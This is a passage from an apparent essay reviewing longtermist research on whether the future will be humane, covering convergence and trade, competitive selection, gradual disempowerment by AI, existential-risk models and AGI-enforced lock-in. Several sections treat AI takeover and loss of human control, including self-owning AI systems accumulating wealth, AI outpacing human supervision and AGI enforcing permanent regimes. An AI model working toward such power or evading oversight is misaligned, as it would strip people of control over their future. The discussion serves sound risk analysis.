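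His own view is milder than the title suggests. He thinks that a great many people, given absolute power, would do far better than an AI that made paperclips, and that much of the danger in such scenarios comes from giving anyone absolute power. People live together today partly because they share some values and partly because laws, rivals and incentives restrain them. But a balance of power among AI systems wouldn't protect humans who had no power of their own, so whoever holds decent values needs enough power for those values to survive.

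One reader replied that even if everyone wanted plenty of tasty food and nobody cared whether anyone else starved, they could all still agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. Another suggested that one person's values may include a wish for others to get what they want, which would keep people's values connected however far each person pursues their own. Both replies work best for people who already exist. Anyone who designs a new mind also designs its wants, so satisfying those wants doesn't show that it was good to create the mind.

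### Was abolition likely?

The abolition of slavery is one of the most encouraging examples of moral change. If it was the likely result of education, wealth and moral argument, those causes might correct other wrongs too. If it depended on a few campaigns that could have failed, it gives us less reason to expect progress.

Enslaved people had every reason to resist wherever slavery existed, and some won, as in the revolution that created Haiti in 1804. Societies with very different religions and economies also came to reject slavery, which suggests that abolition had deep causes. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many countries abolished slave trading and slave ownership because of pressure from Britain. If fifty countries abolished slavery for that reason, they provide little more evidence of deep causes than one country would. The fact that their citizens later sincerely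 opposed slavery doesn't settle the matter either, because people often come to believe what they first accepted under pressure. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

British policy also had causes, and if Britain hadn't acted, similar causes might have led another country to act later. History happened only once, so either account is hard to rule out.

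Even if abolition was likely, the process that led to it may not correct future wrongs. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that society became less cruel to many groups because those groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do these things, and designers could create digital minds that never complain. Factory farming began after 1900 and grew while many human groups were gaining rights. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

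### A trade between two groups

A good future may not require everyone to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in a minority that wants the best outcome and trades with everyone else.

Imagine two groups that own the Milky Way and all the distant galaxies within reach. Group A owns 10% of everything and wants to fill as many distant galaxies as possible with flourishing civilisations. Group B owns 90% and mostly wants a good life near home. We can score each group from 0 to 100 according to how much of what it wants it gets. A's score is the percentage of distant galaxies it owns. B's score is

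98√h + 2d,

where h is its share of the Milky Way and d its share of the distant galaxies, both between 0 and 1. Because of the square root, B's returns near home soon diminish: the first quarter of the Milky Way gives B half of all the value it could get there.

| Arrangement | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 94.8 |
| B gets the whole Milky Way and keeps half of the distant galaxies | 50 | 99 |
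| B gets the whole Milky Way and gives up all the distant galaxies | 100 | 98 |

Both groups prefer either trade to no trade, and in the last row each gets nearly everything it wants. But A's gain depends on the terms of the trade. B could demand the whole Milky Way in exchange for a handful of distant galaxies, which would raise B's score to almost 99.8 and leave A's barely above 10.

The two sides of the dispute about successors might be able to make a similar trade. The *Better Futures Discussion Thread* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. If people who hold the first view mainly want a secure human world, there may be room elsewhere for the successors that the other side hopes for. There is much less to trade if people on the first side object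 to such successors existing anywhere.

Groups can also share resources without dividing them up. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods may find less room for compromise with each other than with an environmentalist.

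### What would break the deal

The trade works because B cares so little about distant galaxies. If B wanted them for monuments, every galaxy it gave to A would be a loss, and A might do little better than its original 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a rough guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about 1% of the people whose wants grow in step with resources. The altruists could therefore buy out everyone who is easily satisfied and still control only about 1% of what remained. It may help to bargain early, before people have satisfied their ordinary wants and begun to care mainly about having more.

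Concentrated power could exclude A from the negotiations. If one person in ten shares A's values and five people chosen at random hold all the power, there is a 59% chance that none of the five shares them. People who seize power are not a random sample, and they may be especially unlikely to care about strangers in distant galaxies.

The groups also need a market, or some other way to make and keep agreements. Under majority rule, B's members could ban whatever A wanted to do with its galaxies. Without enforceable contracts, B could take A's share of the Milky Way and give nothing in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts far more reliable and bargaining much easier, but people would first have to set up institutions that allowed such deals.

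Threats are harder to deal with. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If those people give in, they have less left for anything good, and if they refuse, the animals may suffer. Suppose that people use 98% of all resources well and 2% to carry out threats. If each unit of resources used for threats cancels the good done by ten units, the total value drops from 0.98 to 0.78. If it cancels the good done by fifty, the total falls just below zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not studied threats in depth and that little has been published on the subject, partly because such research might encourage people to make threats.

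### Patience and self-interest

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) considers two ways human motives could lead to a good future. In the first, people who want the best for themselves bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the second, altruists use their influence to create one. Christiano takes the second more seriously. He expects selection to give more influence to kind wishes that many people already have, and doesn't assume that people will become exceptionally altruistic.

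Christiano points out that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want to do with them later. Among agents that plan far ahead, selection therefore doesn't especially favour selfish ones. It favours patient ones, because patient investors save more and grow richer, and people who care about later generations may have more children. He thinks evolution has worked differently so far because animals plan badly and parents can't copy their values into their children, but machine intelligence could remove both limits. Outcomes would then gradually depend less on people's wishes about their own near future and more on their wishes about the long run.

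He thinks those long-run wishes are mostly decent, though he warns that his evidence comes largely from academics and intellectuals. He guesses that, by his own values, a future shaped by those values alone would be perhaps 10 times as good as one shaped by a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests, and probably not 1,000 times as good.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this argument with an equation from evolutionary game theory. If x is a group's share of the population, f the rate at which it spreads and f̄ the average rate, then

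dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

In Crawford's example, patient altruists start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. After ten years the altruists make up about 60%. Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something terrible. They start with 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share then peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics make up about half the population, and falls after that.

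Nobody has measured these rates, and Crawford thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would keep such an advantage. But it is also implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every kind of fanatic. Altruists may also be more hesitant to act drastically because they worry more about unintended consequences. Selection takes time, and people could make irreversible decisions before patient people prevail. When a reader asked whether humane values would survive the transition to machine intelligence, Christiano put the chance above 50% but not as high as 90%.

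Most of the people who made the world richer were trying to enrich themselves and their families, as Adam Smith observed of butchers, brewers and bakers. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that self-interest alone would also produce a near-best future. Self-interested people have little reason to create happy lives that bring them no benefit, and they may gain from creating digital servants whose lives are bad. Christiano likewise worries about a future full of machines that feel nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy.

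Selfish people would still produce some good things, such as knowledge, because those things are useful to them. But they would produce less than people who valued those things for their own sake, just as someone who buys books to be well read will end up with fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that self-interest might be enough if anyone who has a good experience recognizes its value, since everyone might then end up seeking the same experiences. Even then, the best experiences might be so alien that no human could have them.

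### Humane and near-best futures

MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, some arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value limits how likely a great future can be. If no future is worse than extinction, the chance of a mostly-great future can't exceed the expected value divided by 0.5, or 10% to 20%. For a near-best future, worth more than 0.9, the maximum is about 6% to 11%. If some futures are worse than extinction, both limits could be higher, because great futures would have to offset the bad ones. These limits are only as reliable as MacAskill's estimate, but they fit the arguments, since a near-best future seems to require either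 more moral agreement than anyone has good reason to expect or unusually successful trade.

No such limit applies to a humane future, which may be worth almost nothing on MacAskill's scale. People generally want good lives and freedom for themselves, so self-interest and bargaining can secure much of what a humane future requires, as long as power is widely spread. Animals and digital minds have nothing to bargain with, but protecting them may not require a majority. If decent treatment for all digital minds cost 2% of society's resources, a minority that owned 10% could pay for it with a fifth of its share. Legal protection would be safer than payment, because paying people to stop being cruel gives others a reason to threaten cruelty.

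A humane future therefore looks considerably more likely than a near-best one. It is perhaps more likely than not if power stays widely spread, agreements hold and the law protects minds that can't protect themselves. Even then, competition could push people into a future none of them wanted.

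## Outcomes of competition that nobody chose

Nearly everyone alive today depends on farming, although humanity never decided to farm. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* attributes the spread of farming to competition for land. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win when the two fought. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected farming if given the choice. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

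In an "evolutionary future", as Assadi defines it, competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future may be good or bad. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count as one, and neither does a contest that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election. The argument for expecting an evolutionary future runs as follows:

1. People, firms, states and AI systems differ in how much they will sacrifice to compete.
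2. Those that give up humane values to compete better gain a growing share of resources and power.
3. Nobody can stop this.
4. So the long-run future will suit whatever competes best, whether or not anyone wants it.

If the argument is right, k in the earlier arithmetic on selection is below 1, and a humane future is even less likely than its share of the possibilities suggests. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a classic essay on the subject, calls the pressure to sacrifice what we value Moloch, after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the idea to AI.

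### Half a percentage point a year

Even a small competitive disadvantage can be enough for the second premise. Suppose that two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year on it. One reinvests 60% of its income, so its wealth grows by 3% a year. The other spends an extra tenth of its income on leisure, art and care for the weak, reinvests half, and grows by 2.5% a year. After t years, the slower group's share of the total is

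1 / (1 + (1.03/1.025)^t).

The slower group's share of total wealth falls to about 8% after 500 years and under 1% after 1,000. Yet after 500 years the group is about 230,000 times richer than when it started.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources to rivals and die out, or it may carry on undiminished while its share of the world shrinks. He considers both disastrous, because even in the second case the winners use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. His judgement is about how much the future could have been worth, but whether the outcome is humane depends more on whether the winners leave the outcompeted group alone and whether they can themselves suffer.

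### Minds built for work

Bostrom describes two futures in which life becomes ever more complex and intelligent but loses what makes it worth living. In one, people copy their minds into computers and gradually come to buy the abilities they need from others. Someone who can rent a better arithmetic module has no reason to keep her own, and the same may be true of language and even of decisions about her personal life. More efficient rivals overtake people who keep all their own abilities. The resulting society might be richer and cleverer than any before it but contain nobody who feels anything. In the other future, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except monotonous work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

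Bostrom argues that evolution could remove pleasures it produced, because human tastes are badly adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and that depends on people wanting few children and taking years to raise them.

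Minds that can copy themselves would remove both limits. Suppose the economy doubles every year, the number of copied minds doubles every month, and average income starts at 100 times what a mind needs to keep running. Average income would fall to subsistence in just over seven months. A guaranteed minimum income would soon bankrupt whoever paid it unless somebody also limited copying.

The economist Robin Hanson has developed several such forecasts. Assadi draws on Hanson's suggestion that modern prosperity may be a brief interlude between two long periods of subsistence, one before the industrial revolution and one after growth reaches its physical limits. Hanson has also considered space settlement, in which settlers who use resources for anything except further expansion may gradually lose out to those who don't. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of copied human minds.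 Assadi reports that futurist writers disagree about how good life in an evolutionary future would be. Competition might favour workers who enjoy their jobs or workers who are terrified of doing them badly.

People also dance, joke and write music partly to impress each other, and future minds might keep such habits for the same reason. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need, and an auditor could verify someone's abilities using fewer resources than a performance would. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as ceremonies at which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

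He presents these futures as reasons to doubt that evolution leads somewhere good, not as predictions. He argues that the long record of progress is weaker evidence than it looks, because only beings whose ancestors survived can examine their own history. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a record of success.

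We don't know how much being conscious would disadvantage a mind that has to compete. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith points out that consciousness may come with being an intelligent agent that can model itself and the world. If so, even fierce competition would leave a world full of conscious beings. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and doubts that concern for the weak would survive merely because cooperation is useful.

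### Institutions that no longer need people

Bostrom's scenarios require technology that may be far off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through ordinary commercial and political decisions, even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system tried to seize power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states broadly serve people today both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

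People get money mainly by working, and businesses serve them because they have money to spend. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people can. Wages would then disappear, and most people would lose their influence over what the economy produces.

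Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would adopt AI even if many people disliked the result. A company that insisted on close human oversight would make decisions more slowly than its rivals. A trained AI system can be copied, whereas every human expert needs years of training. Employers must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions for human workers, but these largely don't apply to AI systems. If workers expect machines to take over a trade, fewer will train for it, and the shortage will give firms another reason to automate.

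States would have less reason to listen to their citizens if most of their revenue came from taxes on AI profits. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 70 of them from wages. If every worker went on strike, it would lose 70% of its revenue. If it collected 300 units after automation, 6 of them from wages, a strike by everyone who still had a job would cost it 2%.

Culture could change similarly if AI systems took over artistic work and companionship. States and companies might also use AI to influence what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. The economy, culture and the state normally restrain each other, since voters can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain governments. But companies that profit from replacing people would have the money and motive to influence law and opinion, and succeeding would make them richer.

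Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable through investments or state payments while losing influence over how the economy develops. Under absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. For example, suppose the economy grows tenfold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 20%. Human income still doubles, but if land and energy become five times as expensive, people can afford only 40% as much of them as before.

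*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the absolute kind as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through job losses to people being unable to meet their basic needs. On this account, much of the remedy is in how society integrates AI and provides for people, so the outcome depends partly on policy. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process and that it could plausibly end in extinction.

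*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques *Gradual Disempowerment* alongside a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and notes that such accounts assume technological progress will continue without interruption. If AI improved until it could replace half of all workers and then stalled, the other half could still strike, and would still pay taxes and buy things. The forecast is therefore conditional, so any probability given to its conclusion should be multiplied by the probability that progress continues far enough.

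It is also unclear how much the decent treatment of people depends on their usefulness. Many countries pay generous pensions to people who have stopped working, but retired people can vote, and the workers who fund the pensions expect to retire one day. Nobody has observed a society in which almost everyone is supported without working.

### Living on capital

People who own the machines don't need wages. If humans owned every data centre and robot, they would still receive all the income from them and could spend it however they liked. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital could keep people prosperous for a time.

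This would help everyone only if most people owned a lot of capital or the owners shared their income. Owners would also have to keep real control, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise it closely. They also mention that some systems might effectively own themselves.

Even a few self-owning AI systems could eventually hold a large share of the world's wealth. Suppose humans own 99% of all capital, earn 5% a year on it and spend half of that. AI systems own the remaining 1%, earn the same return and spend nothing. The AI systems would own half of everything after about 190 years, though humans would by then be more than a hundred times richer than at the start. A law against AI systems owning property would prevent this if somebody could enforce it everywhere.

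Bostrom has further doubts about relying on markets. Powerful competitors might steal from gentler ones, either openly or by influencing legislation. People who value leisure and friendship might also change their minds, or have children who don't. And if millions of people each wanted such lives to continue into the distant future, each might leave the others to pay for it. He suggests taxing efficient but mindless systems and subsidising minds whose lives have value. The economy could then still use the mindless systems where they bring the largest returns.

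### Copying the winning strategy

Carlsmith thinks human labour clearly won't be competitive in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. If you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard does the work, your love for them directs it, and the children benefit. Similarly, AI systems might do all the work and win every contest while serving human values.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gave this hope its usual name. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

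Applied to the future, the assumption is that humane people with well-aligned AI can gather resources in the same ways as their ruthless rivals. Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both build the same factories and fight or bargain in the same way, and they differ only in what they finally make. In the growth example, the humane group could reinvest 60% of its income, like the other group, and enjoy its leisure later. Both would then grow by 3% a year, and each would keep half of the total.

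A group that copies its competitors can preserve its share of resources but not enlarge it, so humane people need to start with a good share. They also need AI that serves them as effectively as it would serve anyone else. An AI that follows its owners' mistaken instructions may do worse than one free to ignore them, and careless people may hand resources to systems whose aims are quite different from their own.

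The delay could also change the people who accept it. A group that postponed rest and friendship for 500 years might no longer want them by the end. Bostrom suggests that in a long struggle over resources, some might survive only by losing such inclinations or suppressing them for ever, and Carlsmith worries that people come to value the means of competing as ends in themselves. This weakens the hope, described earlier, that selection favours patient altruists, because patience helps only if they remain altruists until the competition ends.

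### Rivals who have nothing to trade

Competition can go badly even when everyone has good reason to stop it. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so a treaty that both could trust would make both better off. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people reach such agreements. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate this problem clearly enough from a harder one.

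The problem is harder when an agent's values themselves give it an advantage. Carlsmith calls agents "locusts" if they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn nearly all of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian would not copy that strategy, because it would burn the resources she wanted the galaxy for. Even the paperclip maker would gladly agree to a slower race, but the locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn the resources.

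Milder disadvantages can also be hard to avoid by copying competitors. Someone who refuses to lie or steal may lose to someone who will, and people who protect fragile human bodies have a weakness an enemy can exploit. A group may also fall behind because it spends time thinking about what is right or takes care to pass on its values unchanged. People can't simply put these things off until the competition is over, as they could with leisure.

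How much damage locusts could do depends partly on whether settled galaxies are easy to defend. One reader of the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The reader also worried that a race to launch spacecraft would favour people who think less before acting. Carlsmith is sceptical of confident claims about war in space.

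He concludes that the best futures probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least against values like those of the locusts. He finds the means frightening because they might include limits on reproduction, technology and the creation of new minds. He also doubts that competitiveness forms a single ranking, since A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. The winner can also depend on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Competition might therefore produce a changing variety of winners instead of settling on one.

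### Three ways to stop the process

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each keep competition from determining the future:

- a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want;
- strong multilateral coordination, in which independent states or other actors agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement;
- a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors because they couldn't conquer it.

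No state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government might form voluntarily, if countries gave more and more authority to international bodies, or through conquest. Industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that if AI gave a similar lead to a country that already had 15%, its share might rise to 95%. But several countries' economies might speed up at the same time, and a much poorer state with nuclear weapons might still be able to defend itself.

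There is better precedent for coordination without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along by one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Countries also agreed to restrict chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But replacing one chemical with another may be much easier than agreeing never to build a more competitive kind of mind.

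Two rational states may fail to reach a bargain that would suit both because they know different things about their strength or can't trust each other's promises. If they agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they might divide the disputed land 60 to 40 instead of fighting. But the stronger side could use its new land to demand more later. Assadi considers remedies such as reliable lie detectors, deposits that a state loses if it breaks a treaty, and jointly built robots that enforce treaties.

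Such robots would have to be free of hidden tricks. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but would accept fakes. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material. Assadi therefore doubts the common view that advanced AI systems will find it easy to trust each other by sharing their code. Current AI systems may understand their own workings little better than people understand their own brains.

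Defence has sometimes protected a way of life that would otherwise have lost to competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept theirs partly because farmers could not yet cross the ocean to reach them. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until none can reach another, but competition may already have determined who lives in them by then.

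Bostrom accepts fewer solutions. He argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power, could control evolution, because a country that subsidised worthwhile lives would fall behind one that didn't. His singleton could be a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself, so it includes much of what Assadi calls coordination. Their main disagreement is about defence. A country that falls behind economically can keep its way of life if nobody can invade it.

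Assadi uses the conditions to set a minimum probability. If competition is bound to determine the future when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of these).

If each of these probabilities is 60%, the minimum is about 22%. A 20% chance that humanity dies out or AI systems seize power first would lower it to 17%. Assadi argues that to dismiss an evolutionary future, you would have to be very confident that at least one condition will hold. You wouldn't need to be as confident about any particular one. If you gave each condition a 79% chance of holding if the previous ones failed, the minimum would be just under 1%.

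The probability could be higher than this minimum, since a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. But the formula also assumes that competition always determines the outcome when nothing on the list prevents it, and there is some evidence against that. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably slow their economic growth. Some constitutions and religious customs have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi replies that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to keep up. If progress eventually slows, competition will have much longer to remove whatever is uncompetitive.

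### How costly, and for how long

Much of the dispute is about how much humane values slow growth and how long that matters. The table shows the slower-growing group's share of all wealth if the two groups start with equal wealth and competition stops at different times. Competition could stop because borders become secure or because a lasting agreement takes effect.

| Yearly growth of the two groups | Competition stops after 200 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
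|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2.5% | 27% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 3% and 2.9% | 45% | 38% | 27% |
| 3% and 2.99% | 49.5% | 49% | 48% |

The result depends almost entirely on the difference in growth multiplied by the number of years. Cutting the difference to a fifth therefore protects the slower group as much as ending the competition five times sooner. The pessimistic argument holds only if humane values bring a lasting growth disadvantage that nobody can postpone or share, and if agreements fail for a long time. If strategy-stealing works, the disadvantage is close to zero and even a very long competition does little harm. For minds that can copy themselves in days, though, a few years might have as much effect as centuries of ordinary growth.

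The table leaves out conquest. Growing by 3% a year for 1,000 years would multiply wealth about seven trillion times, so growth may well reach physical limits before then. After that, a group could gain only at others' expense, and the strength of defence would matter more than the growth rate. A group with 1% of all wealth might be safe if defenders had the advantage, but if attackers had it, even a group with 27% might lose everything in a single war.

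Assadi is cautious about trying to change the outcome. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop it may not achieve much. A world government might work, but it would also raise the risk of a global tyranny with no rivals to bring it down.

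## Whether a humane outcome would last

A society that kept competition under control could still lose everything to a war, an engineered plague or a coup. If its chance of ending is r in every year, its chance of surviving T years is

(1 − r)^T.

At a yearly risk of 0.1%, as in the earlier example, the society's chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 0.005%. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

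The risk therefore has to keep falling, and fall fast enough. If a society's chance of ending is one in two in the first century, one in three in the second, one in four in the third and so on, its chance of surviving 99 centuries is only 1%, and its chance of surviving longer shrinks towards zero. If the chance of ending is instead one in six in the first century and halves every century after that, the society has about a 70% chance of lasting for ever.

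Nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it raises the probability of a long future. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is only one in a million a year. Your estimate of the probability that humanity survives 10,000 years should then be about 10%, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Averaging the two risks before applying the formula would give about 0.01%. The long-run probability therefore depends mostly on how likely the risk is to become tiny.

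### Is the danger temporary?

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or another existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, according to Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord follows the astronomer Carl Sagan in attributing this risk to a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. On this view, people have learned to destroy themselves before learning to manage that ability, but they may be much safer if they survive long enough to become wiser. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis.

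Thorstad's main aim is to question whether reducing existential risk is as overwhelmingly important as many writers claim, but his model also shows how long civilisation could expect to last. The risk is r per century for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s. The chance of getting through the dangerous period is (1 − r)^N, and the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − (1 − r)^N) × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − s)/s.

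With r at 20%, the level Thorstad uses for a pessimistic view, the formula gives these results:

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Expected further centuries if later risk is 1% per century | If later risk is 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 65 | 6,401 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 35 | 3,279 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 14 | 1,077 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 5 | 119 |
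| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4 | 4 |

A long future therefore requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this danger only for a weekend has good reason to concentrate on surviving it, but the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does.

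Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. He argues that if new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous still. He examines three reasons to expect the danger to fall instead and finds that each depends on a claim its supporters haven't established.

One reason the risk might fall is that humanity may grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this growth should be large or how it would cut the risk so sharply. A country with 5% of the world's people already has a stake in their survival, so uniting it with the rest of the world in a single actor would multiply the number of people it cares about by at most twenty. But the hypothesis may need risk to fall by a factor of thousands. Voters might also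 reject a government much more patient than they are.

Better defences are another. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people care less about extra consumption as they grow richer and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk is proportional to

C^ε / H^β,

where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption while producing eight times as much safety cuts the risk to a quarter. Under a range of conditions, the best division of resources eventually drives the risk towards zero.

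Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts two of the model's premises. One is that the risk comes from consumption, while most people who expect a catastrophe worry about technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can even produce dangerous technology. A device for deflecting asteroids, for example, could steer one towards the Earth. The other premise is that societies divide their resources optimally, although each country would rather leave the cost of protecting the world to others. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected that the result comes mainly from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

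The last reason is settlement beyond Earth, which Sagan and the astronomer Milan Ćirković considered essential for long-term survival. Ord is not convinced that it would end the danger. Thorstad agrees that an asteroid is very unlikely to destroy two planets in quick succession, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligent AI that controlled the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere, but building them would take millennia.

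The strength of this objection depends on how many disasters could reach every settlement. If five settlements each have an independent 10% chance of dying out in a century, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out every settlement, adding more settlements can't bring the total risk of extinction below 1%. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) accepts that reducing individual risks won't solve the problem, because new ones seem to keep appearing.

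Thorstad's objections leave the case for falling risk incomplete, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. Someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that risk will fall, and expects two dangerous centuries before it does, should still put the chance of reaching safety at about 13%. The odds of a humane outcome are lower, because Thorstad's model counts only extinction. A humane society can also end without extinction, through a coup or the slow drift that competition causes.

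### How AI could hold a society in place

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. Such an authority could also make other features of society permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) analyse this in terms of preserving information, carrying out intentions and preventing disruption. They call a feature of the world locked in once an event has greatly reduced the uncertainty about that feature's long-run future. On this definition, society can keep changing after a lock-in, as long as the range of likely long-run outcomes has become much narrower.

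In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how a dominant country or alliance could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then either give the AGI control over the police and army or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places and, as the working systems learned and changed, reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

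Copying makes the record of the goals extremely durable. Suppose the AGI keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost copies at the start of each year. The chance of losing all ten is one in 10^20 in a single year and about one in 10^14 over a million years. The main danger is that a war or a design flaw could destroy or corrupt all the copies at once.

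Past rulers died, their successors wanted other things, and their soldiers sometimes rebelled. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have avoided these problems by copying his mind into a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime could also design every new mind to sincerely love the ruler, so that it would not need surveillance or terror. People might also alter themselves. A zealot, for example, could make his faith immune to evidence and remove any wish to undo the change.

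The regime would still have to survive threats from outside. A world government or a single dominant power would have no rivals. Two powers might instead build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify the goals of the other's systems. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if people understood an AGI's internal workings well enough. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill also expects technological surprises to become rarer as people run out of important things to invent.

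Some writers think this case is weaker than it sounds. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticised an earlier version, which assumed that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to create the permanent institution. The danger would then arise only after something close to world peace. The 2025 version doesn't need such an agreement, because one country might gain a large enough lead in AI to impose its own terms. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* described the blog's own earlier discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

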